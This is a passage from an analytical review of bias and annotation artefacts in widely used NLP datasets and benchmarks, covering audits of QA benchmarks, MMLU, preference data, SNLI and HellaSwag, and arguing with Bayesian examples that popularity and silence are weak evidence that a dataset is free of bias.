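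### Popular question-answering benchmarks

The cases so far involve datasets released before 2019. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) examined 30 popular benchmarks that developers use to evaluate current language models. They chose the 20 most cited question-answering benchmarks that researchers were still actively using, and ten others that appeared most often in reports on leading language models. They read the paper that introduced each benchmark and analysed the contents of 20 of the 30 datasets.

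The papers gave little information about who made the data. For 17 of the 29 benchmarks that involved human annotators, the papers gave no demographic information about the annotators. None of the papers gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. All but one of the benchmarks were only in English, and fewer than half of the papers mentioned the language.

Only one paper reported measures to address the representation of social groups. Three acknowledged some kind of social bias. The paper on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, reported using the Winogender schemas to check models trained on the dataset. The documentation for QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation, warned of a possible bias towards famous men. The paper on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stated that there had been no attempt to make it representative and that its question writers tended to call scientists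 "he". About two thirds of the papers mentioned diversity, but in the sense of varied topics, words or questions.

To analyse the data, Kraft and colleagues matched the people and places in the questions with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and looked up their gender, occupation, religion and location. The results included the following:

- **Gender:** All the benchmarks based on Wikipedia had many more men than women. WinoGrande and HellaSwag had the most even ratios. In CommonsenseQA, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".
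- **Religion:** In 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data, Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions.
- **Location:** In BoolQ, 56% of the place names were "United States", 9% were "United Kingdom" and 2% were "Canada". In StrategyQA, the United States had 31% and the United Kingdom 15%, followed by Brazil and Japan with 4% each.

Some of these skews have obvious causes. DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, uses many summaries of American football games, so most of the people in it are men. The skew in CommonsenseQA is harder to excuse, because its questions are about everyday situations in which the person's gender rarely matters. The writers still chose men more than three times as often as women.

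The matching method is less reliable for some datasets. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school maths problems, and most of the people in them are presumably invented. Kraft and colleagues nevertheless matched 480 of these people with real ones. They report that the men's most common occupations included several in sport and the women's were skewed towards entertainment. Some of the 480 may only share a name with the real person. The word counts in CommonsenseQA are stronger evidence because they don't depend on matching.

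Kraft and colleagues call a benchmark socially biased if who or what it mentions is skewed in a way that follows existing inequalities in society. They argue that developers who optimise models for such benchmarks will serve some groups better than others. They did not test any models, so this claim is a prediction. They also studied only popular benchmarks, so they can't say whether these are more skewed than others, but they do show that wide use had not prevented the skews.

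### Western and American questions in MMLU

That analysis did not include MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional questions. In *Global MMLU*, Singh and colleagues (2024) had annotators examine a sample of MMLU's questions and found that 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge. Among the questions that required knowledge of geography, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

A translated question can still test knowledge of the United States. A student in Jakarta who wants a model for Indonesian law learns little from its score on questions about American law, even if the translation is perfect. Singh and colleagues also found that models ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, so the skew in content affected the choice of the best model. It doesn't follow that any of the models served Indonesian users badly.

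Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, studied writing conventions rather than topics. They searched 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, for spellings, date and time formats, and units of measurement that vary between countries. American conventions made up most of the matches in every benchmark, from 62.4% in MedQA to 94.4% in TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figure is less alarming than it seems, because fewer than 8% of that benchmark's questions contained any of these features. When spelling was left out, American conventions were in the minority in three benchmarks.

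Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether a correct answer could lose marks for following a different convention. DROP's official scoring program compares a system's answer with a reference answer. When they rewrote correct answers using another valid spelling, date format or time format, the share scored as exact matches fell from 100% to 33.3%. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 36 to 92 percentage points), and the test used only answers that could be rewritten in this way. Still, the test shows that a system that answers "7 March" could score lower than one that answers "March 7", although both are right. The harm comes from the scoring rule, so correcting it would not require new questions.

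### Preference data for training chatbots

Language models also learn from preference data, which are pairs of responses labeled to show which one a person preferred. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used example, has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Developers use it to make models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2025) audited this dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They examined its contents by hand and automatically, tested how it affected models' safety, and read the 100 most influential papers that cited it. They found problems with the quality of the data and the idea of harmlessness behind it. According to their experiments, these problems can make models' safety behavior differ across demographic groups. Developers had adopted the dataset to reduce harm, but using it could leave some groups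 more exposed than others to the harm that remains.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (July 2026) found test pairs whose labels favoured the wrong response. Such errors are a demographic bias only if they affect some groups more than others, which the researchers did not investigate.

### Skewed content and unequal results

Some of these studies counted who appears in a dataset, and others measured how systems treated different groups. A skewed count does not prove unequal treatment, because one can occur without the other.

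Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Effect of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, found that major question-answering datasets were skewed by gender, nationality and profession. But they found little evidence that systems were less accurate on questions about people of the less represented genders or nationalities. Accuracy varied more with the profession of the person the question was about, which largely reflects the question's topic.

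The amount of bias measured also depends on the test. Swapping the genders in ordinary text made hardly any difference to the neural network trained on OntoNotes, but on WinoBias it scored much higher on sentences that matched gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. Both results are valid, but a company that processes news articles might care more about the result on ordinary text, while one that processes short messages about people at work should worry about the WinoBias gap.

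A classifier can also produce unequal results for a group that is well represented in its training data. AAE was over-represented in the Davidson dataset, but the classifier trained on it wrongly marked AAE tweets as offensive far more often than white-aligned ones. The labels caused the problem, and adding more AAE tweets with the same kind of labels would probably have made it worse. An author who checked only that African Americans were present in the data would have missed this.

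Skewed content can matter even if accuracy is equal across groups. A benchmark with hardly any questions about Africa provides hardly any evidence of how well a model answers them. Stereotypes may also be objectionable whether or not they change a score. Each of these complaints needs its own evidence, as does the separate claim that a system works worse for a particular group. Counting is enough to show that a topic is missing, but showing unequal performance requires error rates for each group.

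The counts affect how much the error rates can show. Gor and colleagues warn that a lack of representation could itself hide evidence of bias. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about people, of which only 30 are about women, and a system answers 80% of the questions about men correctly but only 70% of those about women. That gap amounts to three of the 30 questions, which chance could easily explain. With 500 questions about women, the same gap would amount to 50 questions, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. So if researchers find no difference on the original benchmark, the reason may be only that it has too few questions about women to reveal one.

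## What wide use shows about a dataset

SNLI, OntoNotes, and Waseem and Hovy's tweets were all widely used when researchers reported serious biases in them. Wide use therefore doesn't guarantee that a dataset is sound, but it could still make a bias less likely. If use alone reliably exposed serious biases, an author could count each of a dataset's thousands of users as an informal check.

### What citation and download counts measure

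Citation counts are the usual evidence of a dataset's popularity. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, notes that there are few direct ways to measure how much people use a dataset, so it counts citations of the paper that introduced each one. It was able to do this for 386 of 423 datasets.

Many papers that cite a dataset do not use it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines samples of papers that cited three collections of images of people, or datasets derived from them. Only 152 of 400 papers citing Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) or its derivatives had used any of them, compared with 179 of 276 for MS-Celeb-1M and 114 of 275 for DukeMTMC. Citation counts can also understate use, because some papers use a dataset without citing the paper that introduced it.

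Citations also accumulate over many years, so a high count may reflect past popularity. Kraft and colleagues dealt with this by requiring their most-cited benchmarks to have active leaderboards.

Downloads are another measure of use. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where people share data and models. Only 30.9% had a description that wasn't blank, but these received 95.0% of the downloads. This counts in favour of popular datasets, since their users can at least read something about them. It is unclear whether descriptions attract users or makers write them because their datasets already have users.

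None of these counts shows whether anyone examined the data. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (Cech, Wegen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such examination in 15 papers that used 20 Newsgroups, a standard dataset for sorting texts by topic. The dataset consists of messages from 1990s discussion groups, each labelled with the name of its group. None of the 15 analysed whether the dataset suited its purpose, and only one showed an example message.

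Some of the dataset's peculiarities are easy to find. It exists in three versions, and many of the papers did not make clear which one they used. About 3% of the writers produced a third of the lines, and more than 16% of the lines are quotations from other messages. Cech and colleagues examined the texts and concluded that the labels were too imprecise for a high score to mean much. They also examined MNIST, an equally standard collection of handwritten digits, and found its labels well defined. The 15 papers were the top results on Google Scholar, so they may not be typical. Some authors may also have checked the data without mentioning it.

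### Why researchers choose the same datasets

If researchers chose datasets for their quality, popularity would be a sign of quality even if nobody rechecked the data. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied these choices using Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. To measure how concentrated dataset use was, they analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition.

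Koch and colleagues measured the concentration of dataset use with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers on a task use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if papers use one dataset 68 times and four others 8 times each, the coefficient is 0.60 with their correction for small samples. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

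NLP was a partial exception. Concentration rose more slowly there, and in some versions of the analysis it did not clearly rise at all. NLP papers also used fewer datasets made for other tasks. The median share of papers using such datasets was 27.4% across NLP communities, compared with 71.9% in computer vision. This counts in favour of NLP's popular datasets, since a dataset is more likely to suit the task it was made for. But use is still concentrated. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular.

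Koch and colleagues found that datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses they counted. One innocent explanation is that large datasets are expensive to make. Another is that researchers gain credibility by competing on a dataset that reviewers recognise, even if a more specialised one would suit their question better.

The pattern has continued with large language models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) scored each institution by the citations and GitHub stars of the benchmarks its researchers had helped to make. The Gini coefficient for these scores was 0.89, although a growing number of organisations were producing models. A language model supplied the institutional affiliations, so some may be wrong.

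Popularity can also change for reasons unrelated to the dataset. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that the number of papers using MMLU and GSM8K has risen sharply since 2023. Both benchmarks were at least a year old by then. Researchers presumably began using them because of a new interest in language models, not because they had discovered some merit in the questions.

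A few studies have looked for features that popular benchmarks share. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) compared 20 popular and 20 unpopular datasets in NLP and computer vision. The popular ones tended to contain more separate tests, which makes them convenient for researchers who want to measure several abilities at once.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models. Benchmarks by prominent authors had more citations, and so did those whose code ran without changes. Code quality, as measured by standard tools, made no detectable difference to citations and had no significant link to the authors' prominence. The study did not measure data quality, so a link between data quality and popularity remains possible.

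### How a dataset comes to be taken for granted

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) compare established datasets to infrastructure, which people stop noticing once it works. Making a dataset takes many subjective decisions, but later users tend to forget these or never learn of them. They may then treat the dataset as a neutral scientific object. Denton and colleagues call this naturalization. They also compare benchmarks to the fruit fly, which biologists study partly because it is cheap and easy to handle.

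Their paper proposes a research programme and does not measure how often naturalization happens. The 15 papers on 20 Newsgroups fit the idea, and so does Wiegand and colleagues' remark that many users of the Waseem and Hovy dataset did not know how it had been made, though neither was a test of it.

Economists' theory of information cascades explains how a large group can make the same choice on very little evidence. In a cascade, people who see what others have chosen make the same choice, whatever their own evidence suggests. Suppose two research teams each examine datasets A and B and choose A. A third team examines both and slightly prefers B, but reasons that two opinions outweigh one and also chooses A. A fourth team sees three choices of A and chooses it too, whatever its own evidence suggests. Even after a thousand teams have chosen A this way, their choices reflect only the evidence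 that the first two teams found.

Each team in this example acts reasonably, but later teams can see only the earlier choices and not the reasons for them, so the third team's doubts are lost. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of work on such models and reports that a cascade can block learning completely. Imitation is not always a mistake, because observing others can also combine many people's information efficiently.

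The theory does not show that any particular dataset became popular through a cascade. Researchers also follow others so that they can compare scores, which the example leaves out. A team that thinks B is better may still choose A because nobody would be interested in a result on B. In that case, its choice doesn't even show that it thinks A is good.

### When silence is evidence

If a thousand people use a dataset and none reports a serious bias, it probably has no serious bias that users would easily notice, whatever their reasons for choosing it. But this is an argument from silence, so it doesn't rule out biases that are harder to notice. Similarly, if a thousand people drink from a well and nobody is ill the next day, the water probably contains no fast-acting poison, but it may still contain lead, which does its damage slowly.

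The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally, and that it should mean only that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. How strong that evidence is depends on how probable it would be to find nothing if the thing were there. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, similarly holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed an error in the claim, had there been one.

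For datasets, the relevant quantity is the detection probability, the chance that a given use would reveal a bias if there were one. In a typical use, a researcher trains a model on one part of the data and reports its score on another. This would reveal a damaged file or a missing label, but hardly ever a bias that the training and test data share, such as the link between football and abuse in Waseem and Hovy's tweets, because a model that learns the bias gets a better score.

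People may use a dataset without any interest in its contents. Paullada and colleagues describe a dataset of medical records about diabetes among the Akimel O'odham, a Native American people. Researchers have used it thousands of times as a "toy" task for testing classifiers, though almost any table of numbers would serve that purpose.

Even a discrepancy that anyone could find by comparing two files can go unnoticed. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a dataset that people had used for years before anyone discovered that it had circulated in several versions with different measurements.

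Wide use brings a problem to light only if users who notice it also report it. Peng and colleagues discuss ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which some pictures of people were labelled with racist and misogynistic slurs. Some people knew of these labels earlier, but they came to wide attention only in 2019, about ten years after ImageNet's release. The words were already offensive in 2009, so a change in moral standards does not explain the delay. Peng and colleagues suggest that public concern had grown and that critical papers had become easier to publish. If they are right, the chance that a flaw is detected depends partly on whether a field rewards people for reporting flaws.

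Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to judging missing evidence purely by how probable its absence is. Geologists who study the distant past treat missing evidence as informative even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer defends this because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses, such as whether the evidence would have survived. The same approach could be useful for datasets, since a lack of reported bias might prompt someone to ask whether anybody has looked for it. But an author who cites that lack of reports in an ethics section is usually ending an inquiry, which Brewer's defence doesn't cover.

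### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much silence should change a person's mind. Let p be the probability that a dataset has a certain serious bias, before considering its users. Let s be the probability that all the users would stay silent if the bias were there. To keep things simple, suppose that nobody ever reports a bias that doesn't exist. Then the probability of the bias, given that everyone has been silent, is

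p × s / (p × s + 1 − p).

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose p is 50%, one user in ten reads some of the items, one in ten of those readers notices the bias, and one in ten of those publishes it. Each user then has a detection probability of 0.001. If a thousand users act independently, the probability that all of them stay silent is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Given that silence, the formula puts the probability of a bias at 0.5 × 0.37 / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5), or about 27%. That is lower than the initial 50% but still far from reassuring.

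If the detection probability is zero, s is 1 and the result is 50% again. A million such users would change nothing.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because users of a dataset often read the same papers and run the same code. If none of them knows African American English, for instance, none of them will recognise that the labels are unfair to its speakers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the users share a blind spot that hides the bias. Then, however many users there are, s cannot fall below 0.5, and the probability of a bias cannot fall below 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5), or one third.

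| Users | Detection probability per user | Chance of a shared blind spot | Chance of silence if the bias exists | Probability of the bias after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | None | 37% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | None | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any number | 0 | None | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 68% | 41% |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 50.3% | 33.5% |

The second row best supports the argument from popularity. With 5,000 independent users, even a tiny detection probability makes a bias very unlikely. In the last row, the probability of a bias is still about a third with the same 5,000 users. An author who relies on popularity therefore needs a reason to think that the users don't share a blind spot, and a larger citation count doesn't provide one.

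The number of users is easy to overestimate from citations. If only 38% of the papers that cite a dataset have used it, as in the LFW sample, a thousand citations amount to 380 users. If those users had no blind spot, their silence would lower the probability of bias from 50% to 41%, whereas the silence of a thousand users would lower it to 27%.

The result also depends on how likely bias seemed at the start. Someone who was 90% sure that a dataset was biased, perhaps because crowdworkers wrote its items under instructions like SNLI's, would still be 77% sure after a thousand people had used it without reporting any bias.

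### Use continues after a flaw is known

Researchers often keep using a dataset after its flaws have become public. This weakens the argument that continued use is a good sign because researchers would abandon a dataset with a serious bias, even if they rarely publish what they notice.

Srikanth and Rudinger, for example, used SNLI four years after the hypothesis-only results because they were studying the effect of its artefacts. Others may use it to compare their results with older ones. A count of SNLI's users would include all of these researchers, along with any who had never heard of the artefacts.

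Stronger evidence comes from datasets that researchers kept using after their makers withdrew them. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC both disappeared from their official websites in April 2019, after critics raised concerns about how the images were collected and used. In a 20% sample of the citing papers, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, counting derivatives of each, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 365 for that year. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had noted in an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, that many of the papers using DukeMTMC after its removal appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences.

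These are image datasets, and the main complaints concerned privacy and consent, so the figures may not apply to text datasets with a demographic bias. But withdrawal is about as strong a warning as a dataset's makers can give. If researchers keep using a dataset after its makers withdraw it, they are unlikely to abandon another because of a critical paper.

Many of the users probably did not know about the withdrawal. Most of the later use was of derived datasets, whose users may never have visited the original website. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examined six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or partly removed. Only the makers of Tiny Images publicly asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Three disappeared from their websites with no explanation there. Somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less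 than two months after its removal, and it was still available there when Luccioni and colleagues wrote.

Scientists also keep citing retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 retracted papers and found 397 of them in a large citation index. Later works had cited 53% of these a year or more after the retraction, although the index marked nearly all of them as retracted. Some of the later works may have cited a paper to criticise it, but the study could not reliably establish how many did.

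Continued use is therefore poor evidence that a dataset has no bias, because it would be likely whether or not the dataset was biased. Continued use also suggests that cascades are not the whole explanation for popularity. In the theory, a little public information can change mass behaviour that rests on little evidence, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note. The withdrawal of a dataset is such information, but many researchers did not change their behaviour. Convenience, existing code and the need to compare results could keep people using a dataset they would not choose on its merits.

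### What can be said for popular datasets

One good reason to use a popular dataset is that it attracts more scrutiny than an obscure one. Koch and colleagues consider some concentration on the same datasets "necessary and healthy", because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to establish whether it is a valid test. Researchers who look for biases also tend to choose well-known datasets, as Kraft and colleagues did, so a popular dataset is more likely to have been the subject of a study that could find a bias. This supports the half of step 3 that concerns analysis, but how much depends on what those studies tested.

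Another reason is that known flaws are safer than unknown ones. A researcher who uses SNLI can report a hypothesis-only baseline and give separate scores for the hard items. A new dataset made by a similar method probably has similar artefacts, but nobody has yet published a list of them. This is a sensible reason to choose SNLI, but it doesn't support the six-step argument, because step 4 requires that no serious bias is known.

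Comparability is probably the best reason to use a widely used dataset. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes a field without shared benchmarks. In 152 papers on models that analyse satellite images and similar data, it counted 401 benchmarks, with an average of only 2.6 evaluations each, so readers have few scores to compare. Cebrian and colleagues argue that a few dominant benchmarks make results easier to compare and reproduce, but also have drawbacks. For instance, a field may keep using a benchmark simply because it started with it.

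Researchers can justify using the same dataset as everyone else because it makes their results comparable, whether or not the dataset is good. *FINALLY* (2026), a paper on choosing datasets for recommender systems research, accepts that popular datasets make comparisons easier, but points out that popularity alone does not make them suitable for a particular question. It adds that using several popular datasets may not help much, because algorithms can perform similarly on datasets that look quite different.

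### Whether rankings survive on new data

A biased dataset could still rank systems correctly. If an artefact adds ten points to every system's score, the scores are too high, but the best system still comes first. Several studies have made new test sets for popular benchmarks to check whether the rankings stay the same.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but they ranked in nearly the same order as on the original tests.

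In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, John Miller and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets for SQuAD, a popular dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Systems did about as well on new Wikipedia questions as on the original ones. On the other three sets, the average F1 score, which here measures how much a system's answer overlaps with the right one, fell by 3.8 points for newspaper articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. Systems that did better on SQuAD still tended to do better on the new sets.

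The results for language models are more mixed. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school maths problems to match those in GSM8K. Some families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, which suggests that these models had learned from the original problems or from close copies. The strongest models showed little sign of this.

These studies mainly test whether researchers have tuned their systems to a test set by reusing it for years. They show that heavy reuse often distorts rankings less than feared, which counts in favour of popular benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about bias, because a new test set made by the original procedure will have the original biases, and a system that exploits them will do well on both sets. Miller and colleagues' questions about newspaper, Reddit and Amazon texts are more informative, because those texts came from different sources,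 and systems scored lower on them.

Rankings can also stay the same despite a serious artefact. The three NLI systems that Gururangan and colleagues tested finished in the same order on SNLI's hard items as on its easy ones. But on MMLU, the ranking of models changed when Singh and colleagues separated the culturally sensitive questions from the rest. A report that one system beat another on a popular benchmark may well be right about the order, but it is little evidence of how well either system would treat a particular group of users.

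### Audits that find nothing

The research literature may make serious bias in popular datasets look more common than it is. A researcher who finds a striking bias in a famous dataset has a publishable result, while one who finds nothing may not write it up or may struggle to convince reviewers that it is interesting. The published cases therefore don't show what proportion of popular datasets are seriously biased.

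Suppose researchers audit 100 popular datasets and find a serious bias in 20. They publish all 20 of those audits but only 10 of the other 80. A reader of the literature will see 30 audits, two thirds of which found a serious bias, although the true share is one fifth. The real size of this effect is hard to estimate because there is little record of unpublished audits.

Some studies reduce the problem by choosing several datasets in advance and reporting all the results. Poliak and colleagues did this with ten NLI datasets, including four on which their test found nothing, and Kraft and colleagues did it with 30 benchmarks. Neither study gives a general rate of serious bias, because the first covered a single task and the second measured only certain skews in content.

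The literature can also undercount biased datasets, because an audit may miss a bias and many datasets have never been audited. The true rate of bias could therefore be higher or lower than the literature suggests.

The rate of serious bias among popular datasets is a natural starting point for the Bayesian calculation. If a thousand independent users each have a 0.001 probability of detecting a serious bias in a dataset, and none reports one, the bias becomes less likely. The probability that the dataset has a serious bias falls from 20% to about 8% if the rate is one in five, and from 67% to 42% if the rate is two in three. Both calculations assume that the users have no shared blind spot.

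## What earlier analysis of a dataset shows

Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could correctly label two thirds of SNLI's test items without the premises. Suppose an author cites their paper to argue that SNLI raises no concern about bias because earlier work has analysed it in detail. The citation supports step 2 of the argument, that researchers have analysed the dataset, but the paper's finding contradicts step 4, that no serious bias is known.

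Authors can easily mistake extensive analysis of a dataset for evidence that it is free of bias. Many datasets attract most of their analysis after somebody has found a bias in them. The phrase "extensively analysed" is as true of SNLI, which has known biases, as of a dataset that has passed every test. It can also refer to studies unrelated to bias, such as a study of which items a new model gets wrong.

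### Errors inherited from older datasets

Searching for criticism of a dataset by name can miss problems that its makers copied from elsewhere. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 language models to about 21,000 items. Stronger models usually agree with the key more often than weaker ones do, so Land and Bikel flagged the items where they agreed less often. Of the 200 items that showed this pattern most clearly, 95% had a wrong key, according to a strong language model that compared the possible answers.

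Some of these errors came unchanged from older datasets, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. An author using a newer benchmark might find no published criticism of it, even though the same errors are known in the older dataset.

Other errors came from mechanical rules. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Some items pair a very short "better" response with a detailed one that contains a deliberate mistake, and the short response sometimes contains so little information that the detailed one is still more useful. These errors are systematic, so they amount to a dataset bias rather than isolated mistakes.

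This method misses errors that the models share with the people who wrote the answer key. If both misunderstand a phrase in African American English in the same way, for instance, the models will agree with the wrong answer and the item will appear correct.

### Artefacts that partial-input baselines miss

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, 2019) built versions of SNLI with obvious artefacts that a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of each item, cannot find.

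They made one version by copying every item three times, giving each copy a different label, and replacing the premise with that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three different labels, so it can only guess. A model that also reads the premise can get every item right without understanding anything.

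A premise-only baseline would expose this trick at once, so Feng and colleagues designed a version that defeats both baselines. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
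| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so the label cannot be predicted from an A in the premise or a B in the hypothesis alone, but the two together determine it. The hypotheses in this version still have SNLI's artefacts, which a hypothesis-only model could use. Feng and colleagues also describe a version that consists of only the nine combinations. There, a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, while a model given both can score 100%.

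Nobody would plant such codes in a real benchmark, so Feng and colleagues also looked for natural artefacts of this kind in SNLI. BERT got 70.1% of the items right from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. Researchers call the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong "hard" and treat them as free of artefacts, but with the added noun BERT got 15% of them right.

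One of these items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise that ends with "camera". In similar training items, children who face a camera are smiling, so the model correctly answered "contradiction". Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a person. That is debatable, since someone who knows that a caption about a boy ends with "camera" might also guess that he is smiling. But that would be a guess about typical photographs, and SNLI is supposed to test the comparison of two sentences.

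The failure of a hypothesis-only baseline is therefore evidence that a dataset lacks one kind of artefact. Feng and colleagues compare this result to finding that a patient does not have one particular disease.

### What a random sample can rule out

Authors can also check a dataset by reading some of it. Suppose an author reads 300 randomly chosen items, looking for insulting descriptions of people, and finds none. If a share q of all the items is flawed, the probability of finding no flaw in 300 items is (1 − q)^300. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

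q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

If more than 1% of the items were flawed, a sample of this size would have less than a one in twenty chance of containing no flawed items. This gives 95% confidence that the flaw rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper limit on the flaw rate is about 3/n when a sample of n items contains no flaws.

This limit applies to the dataset as a whole. If the author is worried about insults to one group, only the items about that group count, and there may be very few of them. The table uses the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for small numbers.

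| Group's share of the dataset | Expected items about the group among the 300 | Highest flaw rate compatible with finding none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 60 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 6 | 39% |
| 1% | 3 | 63% |

So if a group appears in 2% of the items, more than a third of the items about it could be insulting, and the author might still find none. To bring this limit down to 1%, the author would have to read about 300 items that mention the group. A random sample would need about 15,000 items to contain that many, but the author could search for them directly.

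The calculation also assumes that the author notices every flaw. An author who notices half of them can rule out a flaw rate above 2% for the whole dataset, and above 79% for the group with six items.

Reading items one at a time will not reveal most annotation artefacts, however large the sample, because each item can be correct on its own. A reader can find the pattern only by counting across items.

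### SWAG and HellaSwag

Some makers have tested for artefacts while building a dataset and removed whatever they detected. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) did this for *SWAG*, a test of common sense with 113,000 questions. Each question has the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings, and the system has to choose the most likely ending.

Zellers and colleagues knew that people leave artefacts when they write wrong answers, so they used a language model to generate 1,023 endings for each caption. They then used a combination of four classifiers to distinguish the real endings from the generated ones by style, and replaced generated endings that were easy to recognise with harder ones. Over many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowdworkers then checked the remaining endings.

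Zellers and colleagues call SWAG "de-biased", and there was evidence for this. FastText got 67% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone but only 29% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. However, one of the models they tested got about 43% from the endings alone. They warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, because they had used their classifiers to check only style.

BERT soon reached 86% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. In the follow-up *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the endings without the captions, and it still got 74.8%. It got 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. They then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, and its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. The old language model's sentences differed so much from human writing that filtering could not remove the difference.

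For the replacement, HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used a better language model to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on the new dataset, while people scored 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues expected future models to catch up, possibly by exploiting new artefacts, and proposed making another dataset when that happened.

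HellaSwag instead became a standard benchmark, and developers were still reporting scores on it years later. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined all 10,042 questions in its validation set, which most researchers use as the test set. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash look for several kinds of problem and compared a sample of its judgements with those of two people. It agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Some of the results were:

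- In 68.6% of the questions, at least one wrong ending had a grammatical error or typo. Only 24.1% of the right endings had one.
- In 85.1%, a wrong ending was utterly implausible in itself, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".
- In 8.0%, more than one ending was correct.

An earlier blog post estimated, from a sample of 300, that 36% of HellaSwag's items contained errors. Chance can hardly explain the gap between 36% and 85.1%, since the margin of error for 300 items is about five percentage points. Chizhov and colleagues looked for more kinds of problem, so the gap is due more to what the auditors counted as a flaw than to how many items they read.

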